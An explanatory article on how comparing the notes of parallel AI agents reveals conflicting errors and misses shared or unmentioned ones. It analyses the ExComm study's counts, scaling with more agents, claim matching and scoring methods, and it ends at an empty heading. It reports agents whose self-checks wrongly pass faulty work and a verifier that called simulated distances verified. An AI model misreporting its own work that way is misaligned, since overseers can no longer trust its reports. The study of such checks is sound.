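# How comparing AI agents' claims reveals errors, and which errors it misses

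## What another agent's claim can and cannot show

Comparing AI agents' claims can reveal mistakes in their work without anyone knowing the right answers in advance. Several agents work separately on the same problem. If two of them give different numbers for the same quantity, at least one has made a mistake, and a person or a program can look for it. If the numbers match, or if only one agent gives one, the comparison reveals no mistake, but the number may still be wrong.

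An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a short program, and reads the result before choosing the next. The paper *ExComm* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to correct one another while they work, defines an agent by its belief, its plan and its tools. The belief is a compact document of the facts the agent has gathered so far, and the plan is a to-do list. After each step, the agent records what it has found in the belief document and, if necessary, changes the plan.

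A claim is one checkable statement in such a document, for example a date, a total or an intermediate result. Parallel agents work on the same problem without seeing one another's documents. Developers run them because two runs of the same model often give different results, and a vote over several runs tends to beat a single run. In *ExComm*'s tests on competition mathematics and general research questions, a vote over four separate agents raised one small model's average score from 34.1% to 39.8%. Running four agents for a vote also produces four sets of notes, whose claims can be compared.

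*ExComm* defines a "factual error" as an intermediate result that an agent derives wrongly, or wrongly continues to hold, and that affects its decisions. A mistyped command that the agent retries a moment later does not count.

### How one false claim spoils later steps

An agent that has written down a false total will use that total in its next calculation. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using agent runs with every step labeled correct or incorrect. In software repair, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of the steps that followed a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs.

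Some of that jump may not be cause and effect, because a hard stretch of a task can produce several errors in a row even if none leads to the next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for cause and effect with a controlled experiment. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was false. They scored each turn on whether the model added correctly to whatever total it had, so an earlier false total did not count against it. Accuracy at the hundredth turn still fell as the share of planted errors rose, and larger models did no better. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this decline, but they too end with a false total if they add correctly to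 a false one.

The mistakes that make a run fail also tend to happen early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the mistake that caused each failure. In the 88 runs from one public collection, the mistake came a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was about two thirds of the run. Even the last step often looks right, since Rahman and colleagues found that it was correct, taken by itself, in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs.

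### Why agents need an outside check

Agents already check their own work, but they miss many of their errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. They rebuilt the state of the machine at the moment when each agent first had a complete solution, ran the official grader on it, and compared the grade with the agent's own verdict. The agents checked their solutions in more than 99% of cases, and these checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but only about half of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were correct.

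These agents could run tests, which helps reveal mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that when the environment gives no error message, an agent notices its first mistake in about one run in seven.

Models seem to miss some mistakes partly because the mistakes are their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output, and tested 14 models that do not reason at length before answering. Their accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in their own output. But having agents read one another's notes may still leave many errors uncaught. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and showed each model its own mistake as if it came from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may lack the knowledge to recognize many of the rest, whoever seems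 to have made them.

A fresh reader may well accept a false claim for the same reason that its author did. Unlike a reader, a second agent that has calculated the same quantity has its own answer to compare with the first. *ExComm* starts from the similar intuition that noticing a disagreement between two records is much easier than finding the error in a single record.

### What disagreement proves and agreement does not

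*ExComm* illustrates the idea with a small step in a larger problem, finding the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8. One agent works out that all such numbers are multiples of 24, goes up to 24 × 4, and records 96. Another stops at 24 × 3 and records 72. We can tell without doing any arithmetic that the two claims cannot both be true, because they answer the same question and it has only one answer.

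Two experts who take the same test and disagree cannot both be entirely correct. This holds in medicine as much as in mathematics because it rests on logic alone. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a formal logic on this point in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. If the two experts agree on every answer, their agreement rules out no possible result, and they may have every answer right or every answer wrong.

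Suppose both agents record 72. That could be because 72 is right or because both stopped too soon. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) criticizes the common practice of having one model audit another because agreement doesn't distinguish cases where both models are correct from cases where both make the same mistake, so identical mistakes go unflagged.

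People are often right to trust agreement, but they rely on further assumptions when they do. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Twenty witnesses, without consulting one another, all name Smith. If no single witness's word has any value as evidence, hearing one of them name Smith leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at one in ten, and so does hearing all twenty, even though their agreement seems to show that Smith must be guilty.

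Suppose there are ten suspects, and each witness names the real culprit one time in ten and otherwise picks one of the nine others at random, which amounts to guessing. If Smith is guilty, the chance that a given witness names Smith is 1/10. If somebody else is guilty, the chance is 9/10 × 1/9, which is also 1/10. Twenty reports naming Smith are therefore equally improbable whether or not Smith is guilty, so they are not evidence either way.

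Suppose instead that each witness names the real culprit half the time, with the false reports still spread evenly over the other suspects. One witness who names Smith raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 10% to 50%, and a second, independent witness raises it to 90%. If the second witness copied the first, the probability stays at 50%. Agreement is evidence to the extent that the witnesses do better than chance and do not make the same mistakes. Capable agents usually do better than chance at the tasks people give them. It is much more doubtful that their mistakes are independent, since parallel agents are often copies of one model with the same instructions.

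Without either assumption, a disagreement shows that at least one agent is wrong, but not which one. Until someone checks, there is equal reason to suspect the agent with 96 and the agent with 72.

### Conflicting, shared and unmentioned errors

Suppose four agents, A to D, work on the problem, and agent A wrongly records 72. The other three agents' records determine what comparison can reveal about this error.

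| Type of error | A | B | C | D | Result of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting, with the truth on record | 72 | 96 | 72 | no claim | A conflict; one of the claims is right |
| Conflicting, with no true claim | 72 | 48 | 72 | no claim | A conflict; every claim is wrong |
| Shared | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | Agreement |
| Unmentioned | 72 | no claim | no claim | no claim | Nothing to compare |

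An error is conflicting if at least one other agent holds an incompatible claim on the same point, whether or not that other claim is true. It is shared if the other agents make it too, and unmentioned if no other agent has said anything on the point. *ExComm* calls shared errors "common" and unmentioned errors "neutral". Both are silent errors, meaning they produce no conflict. An error is also silent if two agents record 72 and the other two record nothing, though this case fits neither definition exactly.

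An error is conflicting even if only one agent contradicts it. If A, C and D all record the wrong number, 72, and only B records the correct one, 96, a majority vote picks 72, but comparing the records still reveals the conflict. An error may be unmentioned at one step because the other agents have not reached the calculation yet or are using a method that doesn't need it. It can become conflicting a few steps later if one of them records a different result. When classifying an error, *ExComm* therefore counts only what the other agents had written by the step at which the error occurred.

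Two conflicting claims can both be false, which is easy to overlook. If agent B multiplies 6 by 8, gets 48, and stops there, the records now hold 72 and 48, which are incompatible and both false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) distinguishes contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. "The number is 96" and "the number is not 96" are contradictories, while "the number is 72" and "the number is 48" are contraries. Most conflicts between agents' records are also contraries, because agents mostly record values and seldom record bare denials. A judge who assumes that one side must be right will here replace one false number with another. Comparing the records has revealed an error, but someone still has to solve the problem again.

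### Detectable, detected, corrected

A detectable error can go unnoticed, and agents can notice an error without correcting it. The 72 becomes detectable once one record contains 72 and another contains 96. A person, a program or another agent detects the error by comparing the two records and noticing the conflict. To correct it, the agent that held 72 has to adopt 96 and redo any work it based on 72.

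In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%) that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the run contradicted the mistake before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 of the 68, the contradicting evidence was in an agent's input and no agent ever mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on; one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, and in only 3 of these did the flag come from an agent other than the one at fault or its coordinator. No response in any run fully removed the false information. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

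That last result is less damning than it looks. The study covers only failed runs, and a team that catches and fully repairs its decisive mistake will usually succeed, so it would seldom appear in the sample. A language model also did the annotation, and no human checked its reliability. Finally, the teams had divided roles, and much of the contradicting evidence came from web pages and tools, so the percentages do not apply directly to parallel agents.

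In Luo and colleagues' study, which included successful runs, detecting an error also did not guarantee repairing it. The agents detected 61% of wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, so they found and fixed about three in ten. *ExComm* reports that about seven in ten errors conflicted with another agent's claim. That figure counts detectable errors, so it is the most that comparison alone could have caught in those runs.

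## How many errors meet a conflicting claim

The figure of seven in ten comes from one short analysis in *ExComm*, published in May 2026. The researchers sorted each agent's mistakes by what the other agents had written on the same point. Nobody seems to have repeated the count, so the figure's reliability depends heavily on their method.

### The problems and the critics

The agents worked on two sets of problems. One was the 2024 and 2025 exams of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour contest of 15 questions for school students who have done well in an earlier round. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a guess is unlikely to be right. The agents could write and run Python code.

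The other set was GAIA, a test for general assistants. Its 466 questions, described by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) in *GAIA*, are conceptually simple for people but require an assistant to browse the web, handle images as well as text, and use tools. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The questions come in three levels. A Level 1 task typically needs one tool or a short chain of reasoning, while a Level 3 task needs a long plan with many intermediate actions, according to *Benchmark*, a guide from Princeton HAL, a Princeton University project that evaluates agents. The agents also had web search and file tools for these questions.

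Four copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, worked on each problem without communicating. They made plenty of mistakes to study. A single copy solved 61.4% of the 2024 AIME problems and 46.1% of the 2025 ones. On GAIA, its scores fell from 35.8% at Level 1 to 5.9% at Level 3.

To find the mistakes, the researchers used critics, language models instructed to look for errors. A critic read one agent's log at a time, alongside a reference solution and the correct answer, and listed each factual error and the step where it first appeared. If the agent's final answer was wrong, the critic had to name at least one error that the agent never corrected.

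For each error on the list, a critic then read the other three agents' logs up to the same step and put the error in one of five categories. Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite itself each served as the critic, and the percentages are averages over the three.

| Category | What the other three logs contain | AIME | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting, truth on record | At least one has the correct value | 71.5% (with the next row) | 67.0% (with the next row) |
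| Conflicting, no true claim | At least one has a different value, also wrong | included above | included above |
| Shared | All three make the same error | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| Unmentioned | None discusses the point | 22.9% | 19.4% |
| Not an error | The first critic's finding was mistaken | excluded | excluded |

Unmentioned errors outnumber shared ones on both tests. On AIME there are about four unmentioned errors for every shared one, a gap of 17.3 percentage points. On GAIA the ratio is about 1.4 to 1, and the gap is 5.8 points. Replacing one of the copies with a different model might expose some shared errors, but it would not expose a false claim about a quantity that no other agent works out.

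Shared errors were more than twice as common on GAIA as on AIME. There are many ways to get a competition problem wrong, and separate runs tend to make different mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports this pattern for final answers. Even when a model looked confident and was wrong on AIME, its runs often had no wrong number in common, whereas on multiple-choice science questions, runs repeatedly chose the same wrong option. GAIA questions are not multiple choice, but agents that search the web may land on the same misleading page.

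*ExComm* does not report how many errors these percentages are based on. The two years of AIME contain 60 problems, so one set of runs by four agents makes 240 attempts. At a single agent's accuracy, about 110 of those would fail, each with at least one error. With 110 errors, chance could easily move a share of 71.5% by four points in either direction, and by more if errors on the same problem tend to fall in the same category. The difference between 71.5% and 67.0% may therefore be due to chance, but the difference in shared errors is harder to explain that way.

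### What the count takes in

The critics' instructions separated conflicts in which the right value is on record from those in which every competing value is wrong, but the table merges the two, and *ExComm* doesn't report them separately. Even if it did, the separate counts would be less reliable than the total. The instructions for the sorting stage include the question, a description of the error and the other agents' logs, but no reference solution, so the critic has to rely on the description or work out the right value itself to tell the two kinds apart.

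The wording for the second kind, "a DIFFERENT value/fact on the same topic", is also loose, because two different facts on the same topic can be compatible. For example, one agent might wrongly record that a film came out in 1994, and another might wrongly record that shooting began in 1991. These claims don't contradict each other, but a critic that follows the instructions literally could still classify the first error as conflicting. The 71.5% may therefore include some errors that a strict comparison would not flag.

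When two agents make the same error and the other two record nothing, the error is neither shared nor unmentioned, but the critic must still choose exactly one category. Choosing either of those two leaves the conflicting share unchanged but affects the ratio of unmentioned to shared errors. If critics label most of these cases "unmentioned", agents repeat one another's mistakes more often than the four-to-one ratio suggests.

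The 5.6% figure for shared errors is also misleading because it covers only errors that every agent made. If three agents wrongly record 72 and only the fourth records 96, all three errors count as conflicting. The first critic reads each agent's log separately, so that one mistake presumably enters the count three times. The share of errors that most agents made could therefore be much larger than 5.6%.

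However, the count leaves out errors that another agent contradicts only later, because the critic reads the other logs only up to the step of the error. A procedure that compares records after every step has more chances to catch such an error, though by then the agent that made it may have built on it.

It is unclear how accurate the critics are. *ExComm* adapted their method from ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution, on which strong models agreed closely with human annotators. But *ExComm* reports no human check of its own critics, and GAIA logs full of web searches are very different from written proofs. Language models also struggle to find the exact step where an error occurs. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best method for tracing a failed run to its source named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right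 step in only 50.0%. *ExComm*'s critics had a reference solution, which should help a lot. But the step still matters because it determines how much of the other logs the second critic reads. Dating errors too late will raise the number of conflicts found, and dating them too early will lower it.

Averaging over three critics reduces the influence of any one of them, but *ExComm* does not report how much their results differed. An average near 71.5% could come from three similar shares or from shares of about 60%, 70% and 85%. One of the critics is also the model that made the mistakes.

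Finally, the test for "detectable" is generous. The second critic has a description of the error and only has to look for a claim that conflicts with it. A person or program comparing agents in real use has no such description and must notice the conflict among everything else the agents wrote. The critic also reads the agents' logs, which may contain claims that never reach the compact belief documents *ExComm* compares in operation. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) tests the separate ability to notice conflicts by planting 73 conflicting numbers in the documents for 11 due-diligence tasks and checking whether the agents' reports flag them. In *ExComm*'s experiments, agents running the full procedure corrected an average of 38.7% of their errors, well short of seven in ten.

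### What more agents would add

More agents mean more chances that somebody contradicts a false claim. Let c be the probability that any one other agent holds a conflicting claim, and suppose for the moment that c is the same for every error and that the other agents conflict with it independently. With N agents there are N − 1 others, and the error stays silent only if none of them conflicts with it. The probability of at least one conflict is therefore

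1 − (1 − c)^(N − 1).

With four agents on AIME, 71.5% of errors met a conflicting claim, so (1 − c)³ = 0.285 and c is about 0.34. The formula then gives about 34% for two agents and 1 − 0.66⁷, or about 95%, for eight. The GAIA figure gives a c of about 0.31 and roughly 92% for eight agents. Gorbett and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for a pair of models coverage, and they measure it on the errors of the more accurate model.

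These projections are too optimistic because c varies between errors. Some errors, such as a miscopied digit, are unlikely to recur in another run of the model. Others rarely meet a conflicting claim, because the wording of a problem may lead the model to the same misreading nearly every time, or the false claim may concern a detail that hardly any run checks. Four agents will contradict most errors of the first kind, so the errors that remain are mostly of the second kind, and a fifth copy will contradict few of them.

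The effect is large even in simple cases. Suppose that no copy of the model ever contradicts a certain fifth of the errors, and that c is about 0.53 for the rest. Four agents then expose 71.5% of errors, as measured, but eight expose only about 80%, which is the most that any number of agents could expose. Or suppose that c is spread evenly between 0 and 1. N agents then leave 1/N of the errors unexposed, so four agents expose 75%, close to the AIME result, and eight expose 87.5%.

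| Number of agents | Same c (0.34) for every error | c spread evenly from 0 to 1 | One fifth of errors never contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 50% | 42% |
| 4 | 71.5% | 75% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 95% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 94% | 80% |

Separate runs of one model can produce this pattern even if they are independent on each error, as long as c differs from error to error. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) draws the same distinction for final answers. Runs may agree on a wrong answer because the question itself leads most of them to it, or because of some further dependence between the runs. The first cause alone is enough to make the projection wrong. If four agents expose 71.5% of errors, eight independent runs could expose at most 95%, and only if c is the same for every error. At the other extreme, the remaining 28.5% never meet a conflicting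 claim, and the four extra agents expose nothing new.

A similar gap between single problems and averages appears when a model gets many attempts at a problem and needs only one success. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied 128 mathematics problems and found that the failure rate on each one falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts. The average failure rate over all the problems falls much more slowly, as a power law, because a single attempt almost never succeeds on a small group of them. After many attempts, those problems make up nearly all the remaining failures.

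*ExComm*'s logs could narrow the range without new runs. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves a limit on what one more agent can add when agents pick out items, such as documents, for a human expert to judge. The proof assumes only that the agents are interchangeable, as copies with identical instructions are, and they need not be independent. Applied to errors, one more agent can add at most the share that exactly one of the k other agents contradicts, divided by k. An error that only the new agent contradicts is one that the first k − 1 agents missed, and the kth agent was just as likely as the new one to contradict an error they missed. Since each of the k agents is equally likely to be the only one that contradicts an error, the kth agent accounts for 1/k of that share.

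Suppose that, for 30% of the AIME errors, exactly one of the three other agents contradicted the error. A fifth agent could then raise the conflicting share by at most 10 points, to 81.5%. *ExComm* does not report how many agents contradicted each error, and it gives no breakdown of error types for its eight-agent runs. The limit applies only if the fifth agent is another copy of the same model, since a different model might avoid mistakes that every copy makes.

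### Whether the figure carries over to stronger models

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite is a weak model by the standards of late 2026. On Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, a system that combines several models reached 93.36% in June 2026. Stronger systems make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may be more alike.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), each model answered each question from the American law school admission test five times. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35–45% of questions. The strongest models made few mistakes, but they typically repeated each one in all five runs. For errors like those, c is close to zero, and more copies of the model would only repeat them. The test is multiple choice, however, so there are far fewer ways to be wrong than in the intermediate results of a long calculation.

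Reasoning at length seems to have a similar effect, even when answers are open-ended. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and compared their wrong answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from separate runs were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. On open-ended questions, the models produced 43–65% as many different answers with reasoning as without it. The study compared final answers, and the intermediate claims in agents' records might behave differently, but the result gives some reason to expect a larger shared portion of errors from models that reason well.

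One count from outside language models is much worse than *ExComm*'s. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two conventional classifiers to rate the severity of network attacks and combined their verdicts. The two classifiers agreed in 57.2% of the cases that the combined system got wrong. On hospital readmissions the figure was about 39%. Identical mistakes are much easier to make with two classifiers and three or four possible ratings than among four agents writing free-form notes. A classifier also always gives a verdict, so no errors go unmentioned. When the researchers replaced one of the network classifiers with a heavier version, its accuracy rose by about half a percentage point, and the share of errors hidden by agreement rose from 55.5% to 57.2%.

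## How a conflict between two records is found

A procedure that compares agents while they work finds conflicts in four steps. A program, usually a language model with instructions, splits each record into claims. It then matches claims that are about the same point, checks whether they are compatible, and notes which agent made each one. A mistake at any step can hide a real conflict or produce a false one.

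### From a log to a recorded conflict

An agent's raw log contains searches, program output, abandoned attempts and remarks such as "so the first part gives 96". Nobody can compare that remark with another agent's notes until it is rewritten as a statement that makes sense by itself, such as "The largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8 is 96."

The first agent's 96 and the second agent's 72 conflict only because both are given as answers to the same question. If the second agent had written only that 72 is divisible by both 6 and 8, its note would have been correct and compatible with the first agent's answer.

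*ExComm* leaves most of the cutting to the agents, which write their findings into their belief documents. A result that an agent leaves out of its document drops out of the comparison. A component called the consistency module then takes in all the documents together and looks for sets of claims that cannot all be true. For the example above, it creates this entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
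| Agents | 1 and 2 |
| Description | Disagreement over which two-digit multiple of both 6 and 8 is the largest |
| Claims | 96 (agent 1); 72 (agent 2) |

An entry can hold more than two claims, so if a third agent had recorded 48, the module would add that claim to the same entry. The module may also flag an error in one agent's document that no other agent contradicts, but then it has to detect the error without a second answer to compare.

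All the entries go into a report, and a separate process with access to tools works out which claims are true. It sends each result only to the agents listed in the entry. If the module overlooks a third agent that also holds 72, that agent does not receive the correction.

### Matching claims on the same point

A model can read four short documents together in one pass. With longer records, the number of comparisons grows quickly. Four agents form six pairs, and if each agent makes 30 claims, each pair has 30 × 30 pairs of claims to compare, for a total of 5,400 comparisons. Almost all of them would be between unrelated claims.

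Developers often avoid this by turning each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for claims with similar meanings. The program then compares each claim only with its nearest neighbors. With five neighbors per claim, the 120 claims above need at most 600 comparisons.

*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a memory system for a single agent that uses this shortcut. Before MOSAIC stores a new item, it retrieves the most similar items already in memory and asks a language model whether the new one contradicts any of them. MOSAIC compares an agent's new information with that agent's earlier notes, but it has to solve the same matching problem as a program that compares two agents.

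The researchers planted 50 errors in clinical guidelines for high blood pressure. In one case they changed the target from below 130/80 to below 160/100. MOSAIC detected 33 of the 50 conflicts (66%), while the best of six other memory systems detected 7 (14%). The comparison favors MOSAIC, because the other systems have no step that checks new items for conflicts, and they ran on GPT-4o while MOSAIC ran on a 2026 Qwen model. The score also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a system that flagged every item in the guidelines would have scored 100%.

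Zhao and colleagues attribute about 60% of the 17 misses to logical contradictions between items too far apart in the memory for the neighbor search to retrieve together. One kind of logical error in the test paired a rule to prescribe a drug when a measure of kidney function is below 30 with a rule against prescribing it when the measure is below 45. Every patient below 30 is also below 45, so the rules conflict, but a program cannot detect the conflict if it never retrieves both rules together.

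They attribute the other 40% or so to pairs of numbers, both in a plausible range, that the language model did not clearly recognize as contradictory. Two different targets for the same patients are incompatible even if a doctor could defend either one, so plausibility is the wrong test here.

The study's breakdown does not quite fit these shares. MOSAIC missed 8 of the 23 logical errors, 5 of the 14 numerical errors, and 4 of the 13 semantic errors, such as a drug wrongly listed as unsuitable for a group of patients. Logical errors make up 47% of the 17 misses and numerical errors 29%, and neither reason accounts for the four semantic ones. Both explanations are believable, but the percentages are rough.

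MOSAIC also missed a larger share of the explicit contradictions (14 of 39) than of those that take several steps of reasoning to see (3 of 11). With so few errors, the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that bringing the two statements together was harder than judging whether they conflicted.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

Once the program has matched two claims, it can apply a test from natural language inference, a long-established task in language processing. The test takes one statement as the premise and sorts a second statement, the hypothesis, into one of three classes. With the premise "The largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8 is 96", the classes look like this:

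| Class | Meaning | Example of a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | If the premise is true, so is the hypothesis | 96 is divisible by 8 |
| Contradiction | The two cannot both be true | The largest such number is 72 |
| Neutral | The premise does not settle the matter | The answer to the whole problem is 204 |

If one claim contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so a program searching for conflicts can compare them in either order. Entailment may hold in only one direction. The premise in the table entails that 96 is divisible by 8, but being divisible by 8 does not show that 96 is the largest number of its kind. To establish that two agents have made the same claim, a program must check that each claim entails the other.

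The class can also depend on the question. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two statements, that Jack is working in the park and that Jack is sleeping in the park. They contradict each other about what Jack is doing but agree about where he is. In the paper's test, a model receives two texts and a question and must decide how the texts relate on that question alone. Models were less accurate without the question, and even with it, no method exceeded 83% on any of the four sets of examples.

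Some of that shortfall may come from mislabeled examples in the test, since the researchers agreed with 76% to 94% of the labels when they checked 33 to 51 examples from each set by hand. Even so, the result supports using a description field like *ExComm*'s, which states the question that the conflicting claims answer.

### How methods treat silence

If one agent makes a claim and another says nothing on the point, the three-way test gives "neutral". Methods score this result differently, so the same claim can receive anything from the best possible score to the worst.

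Many of these methods come from research on hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up. Researchers ask one model the same question several times and compare the answers. Manakul and colleagues introduced a well-known version, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. It relies on the idea that facts a model has learned tend to recur across answers, while invented details vary.

One variant of SelfCheckGPT runs the three-way test, discards the probability of "neutral", and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to one. Another asks a language model whether a second answer supports the sentence being checked, and counts a "no" fully against the sentence. In this variant, an answer that doesn't mention the point therefore counts against the sentence as much as one that contradicts it.

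*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) uses a judge model to compare each part of an answer with several other answers. Each comparison scores 0 if the other answer supports that part, 0.5 if it doesn't address it, and 1 if it contradicts it. The method then takes a weighted average of these scores.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, describes a score that compares whole answers. The agreement between two answers is the number of claims they share, divided by the number of different claims that appear in either. With K answers, the hallucination score is one minus the average agreement over all pairs:

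score = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × (sum of the agreements over all pairs).

A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose agent A records three claims about the numbers divisible by both 6 and 8: the smallest is 24, the largest with two digits is 96, and there are five with two digits. The last claim is false, because there are only four (24, 48, 72 and 96). Agents B, C and D each record the first two claims, but none of them counts the numbers.

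A shares two of three claims with each of the others, so those three pairs have an agreement of 2/3. B, C and D have identical records, so the other three pairs have an agreement of 1. The average agreement is 5/6, so the overlap score is 1/6, or about 0.17.

Now suppose B, C and D had each recorded that there are four such numbers. A would then share two of four different claims with each of them, so the average agreement would fall to 0.75 and the score would be 0.25.

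| Method | B, C and D do not mention the count | B, C and D record "four" |
|---|---|---|
| Count only contradictions | 0 | 1 |
| Discard the neutral probability | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Score silence as 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ask whether the other record supports the claim | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap of whole records | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The score in the second row is unstable when the other rows indicate no conflict. If the test gives a probability of 0.90 to "neutral", 0.06 to "entailment" and 0.04 to "contradiction", the rescaled score is 0.04/0.10, or 0.4. Swapping the two small probabilities raises it to 0.6. The score depends entirely on how the test splits the 10% of probability that it did not give to "neutral", the correct class.

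The overlap score cannot distinguish a contradiction from two unrelated claims. If B, C and D had all recorded that 48 is half of 96, which has nothing to do with A's count, the score would still have been 0.25. In Cherif's experiments, on 600 answers from four small models, the score ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one only about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

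When one model answers the same short question several times, it makes some sense to doubt a detail that appears in only one answer, since the model may have invented it. Even then, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found that detectors based on this idea mainly measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct. With parallel agents, there is less reason to doubt a claim because only one record contains it. Agents that take different routes to a solution need different intermediate results, so such claims are normal.

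### Absent is not contradicted

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured what happens when a detector confuses missing support with contradiction. They had three small models answer 300 questions with short reference answers, then labeled all 900 answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or made a specific false claim, but not if it only added a true detail missing from the reference.

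An automatic test that accepted an answer only if the reference entailed it did very badly against these labels, flagging 468 of the roughly 500 answers the human annotator had accepted. It missed only six hallucinations, as expected of a test that flags nearly every answer.

Language models acting as judges made the same mistake when their instructions asked for support from the reference. Over the 900 answers, GPT-5.4 produced 381 false alarms and 4 misses. When the instructions distinguished absence from contradiction, it produced 76 false alarms and 47 misses. Claude Opus 4.7 produced only 84 false alarms under the original instructions, so capable models can respond very differently to the same instructions.

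The new instructions were also more detailed, which might have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore tested short and detailed versions of both criteria with GPT-5-mini. Changing the criterion improved agreement with the human labels, while adding detail made no detectable difference.

In that study, the reference answers were supposed to be correct. When a program compares two agents, neither record can be presumed correct, so there is even less reason to count a claim as wrong because the other record omits it. The program should keep separate lists of matching claims, conflicting claims and claims that only one agent makes. If it merges the last two, it can no longer distinguish conflicting errors from unmentioned ones.

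### Whose claim is it?

A record may contain a claim that its author does not hold. An agent that has read a teammate's message might write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task specifies Barcelona. If a program splits this sentence into claims without noting who makes them, it will list Lisbon as the agent's own claim.

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this mistake in the saved outputs of an earlier, unpublished version of the study. A planner, a booking agent and an advisor, all AI agents, planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent received everything its teammates wrote. A judge model checked the outputs against six facts and flagged any statement incompatible with them. The average share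 of facts flagged rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them, and Rodrigues concluded that the false information was spreading from agent to agent.

For the new analysis, three judge models from different companies labeled 1,832 saved outputs. For each fact, they labeled whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to someone else, asserted the correct value, or did not address the fact. The share of facts on which agents asserted a wrong value did not rise when they exchanged messages (change of −0.021, 95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004). When Rodrigues also counted wrong values attributed to someone else, the share rose by 0.200, which reproduced most of the original effect.

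Of the 50 outputs by teammates who had received the wrong destination, 49 attributed that destination to another agent or source, and one gave the correct destination. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that the error had spread. The original judge had penalized agents for reporting a conflict, even though a team needs them to report it.

The new result is also limited, because it includes only ten trials with messages and no human has checked the judges' labels. The agents' instructions told them to point out discrepancies, though they still reported wrong values when Rodrigues removed those instructions in later trials. In 40 new trials of each kind with the original instructions, the share of asserted errors fell by 0.051 if two judges had to agree on a label, but rose by 0.016 if one was enough. A little false information may therefore have spread, but far less than the original score suggested.

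This mistake would be especially harmful in a program that compares records. The program would list the planner and the advisor as having the same wrong destination as the booking agent, so a conflict that both had noticed would look like a shared error.

The same difficulty can arise in *ExComm* after a correction, even though its agents do not read one another's documents. The consistency module adds its result to an agent's document as an outside suggestion and leaves the old claim in place. Agent 2's document then contains both the agent's claim of 72 and a note that the answer is 96. At the next comparison, the module has to recognize the 96 as a suggestion that the agent may not have accepted.

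### False conflicts and missed conflicts

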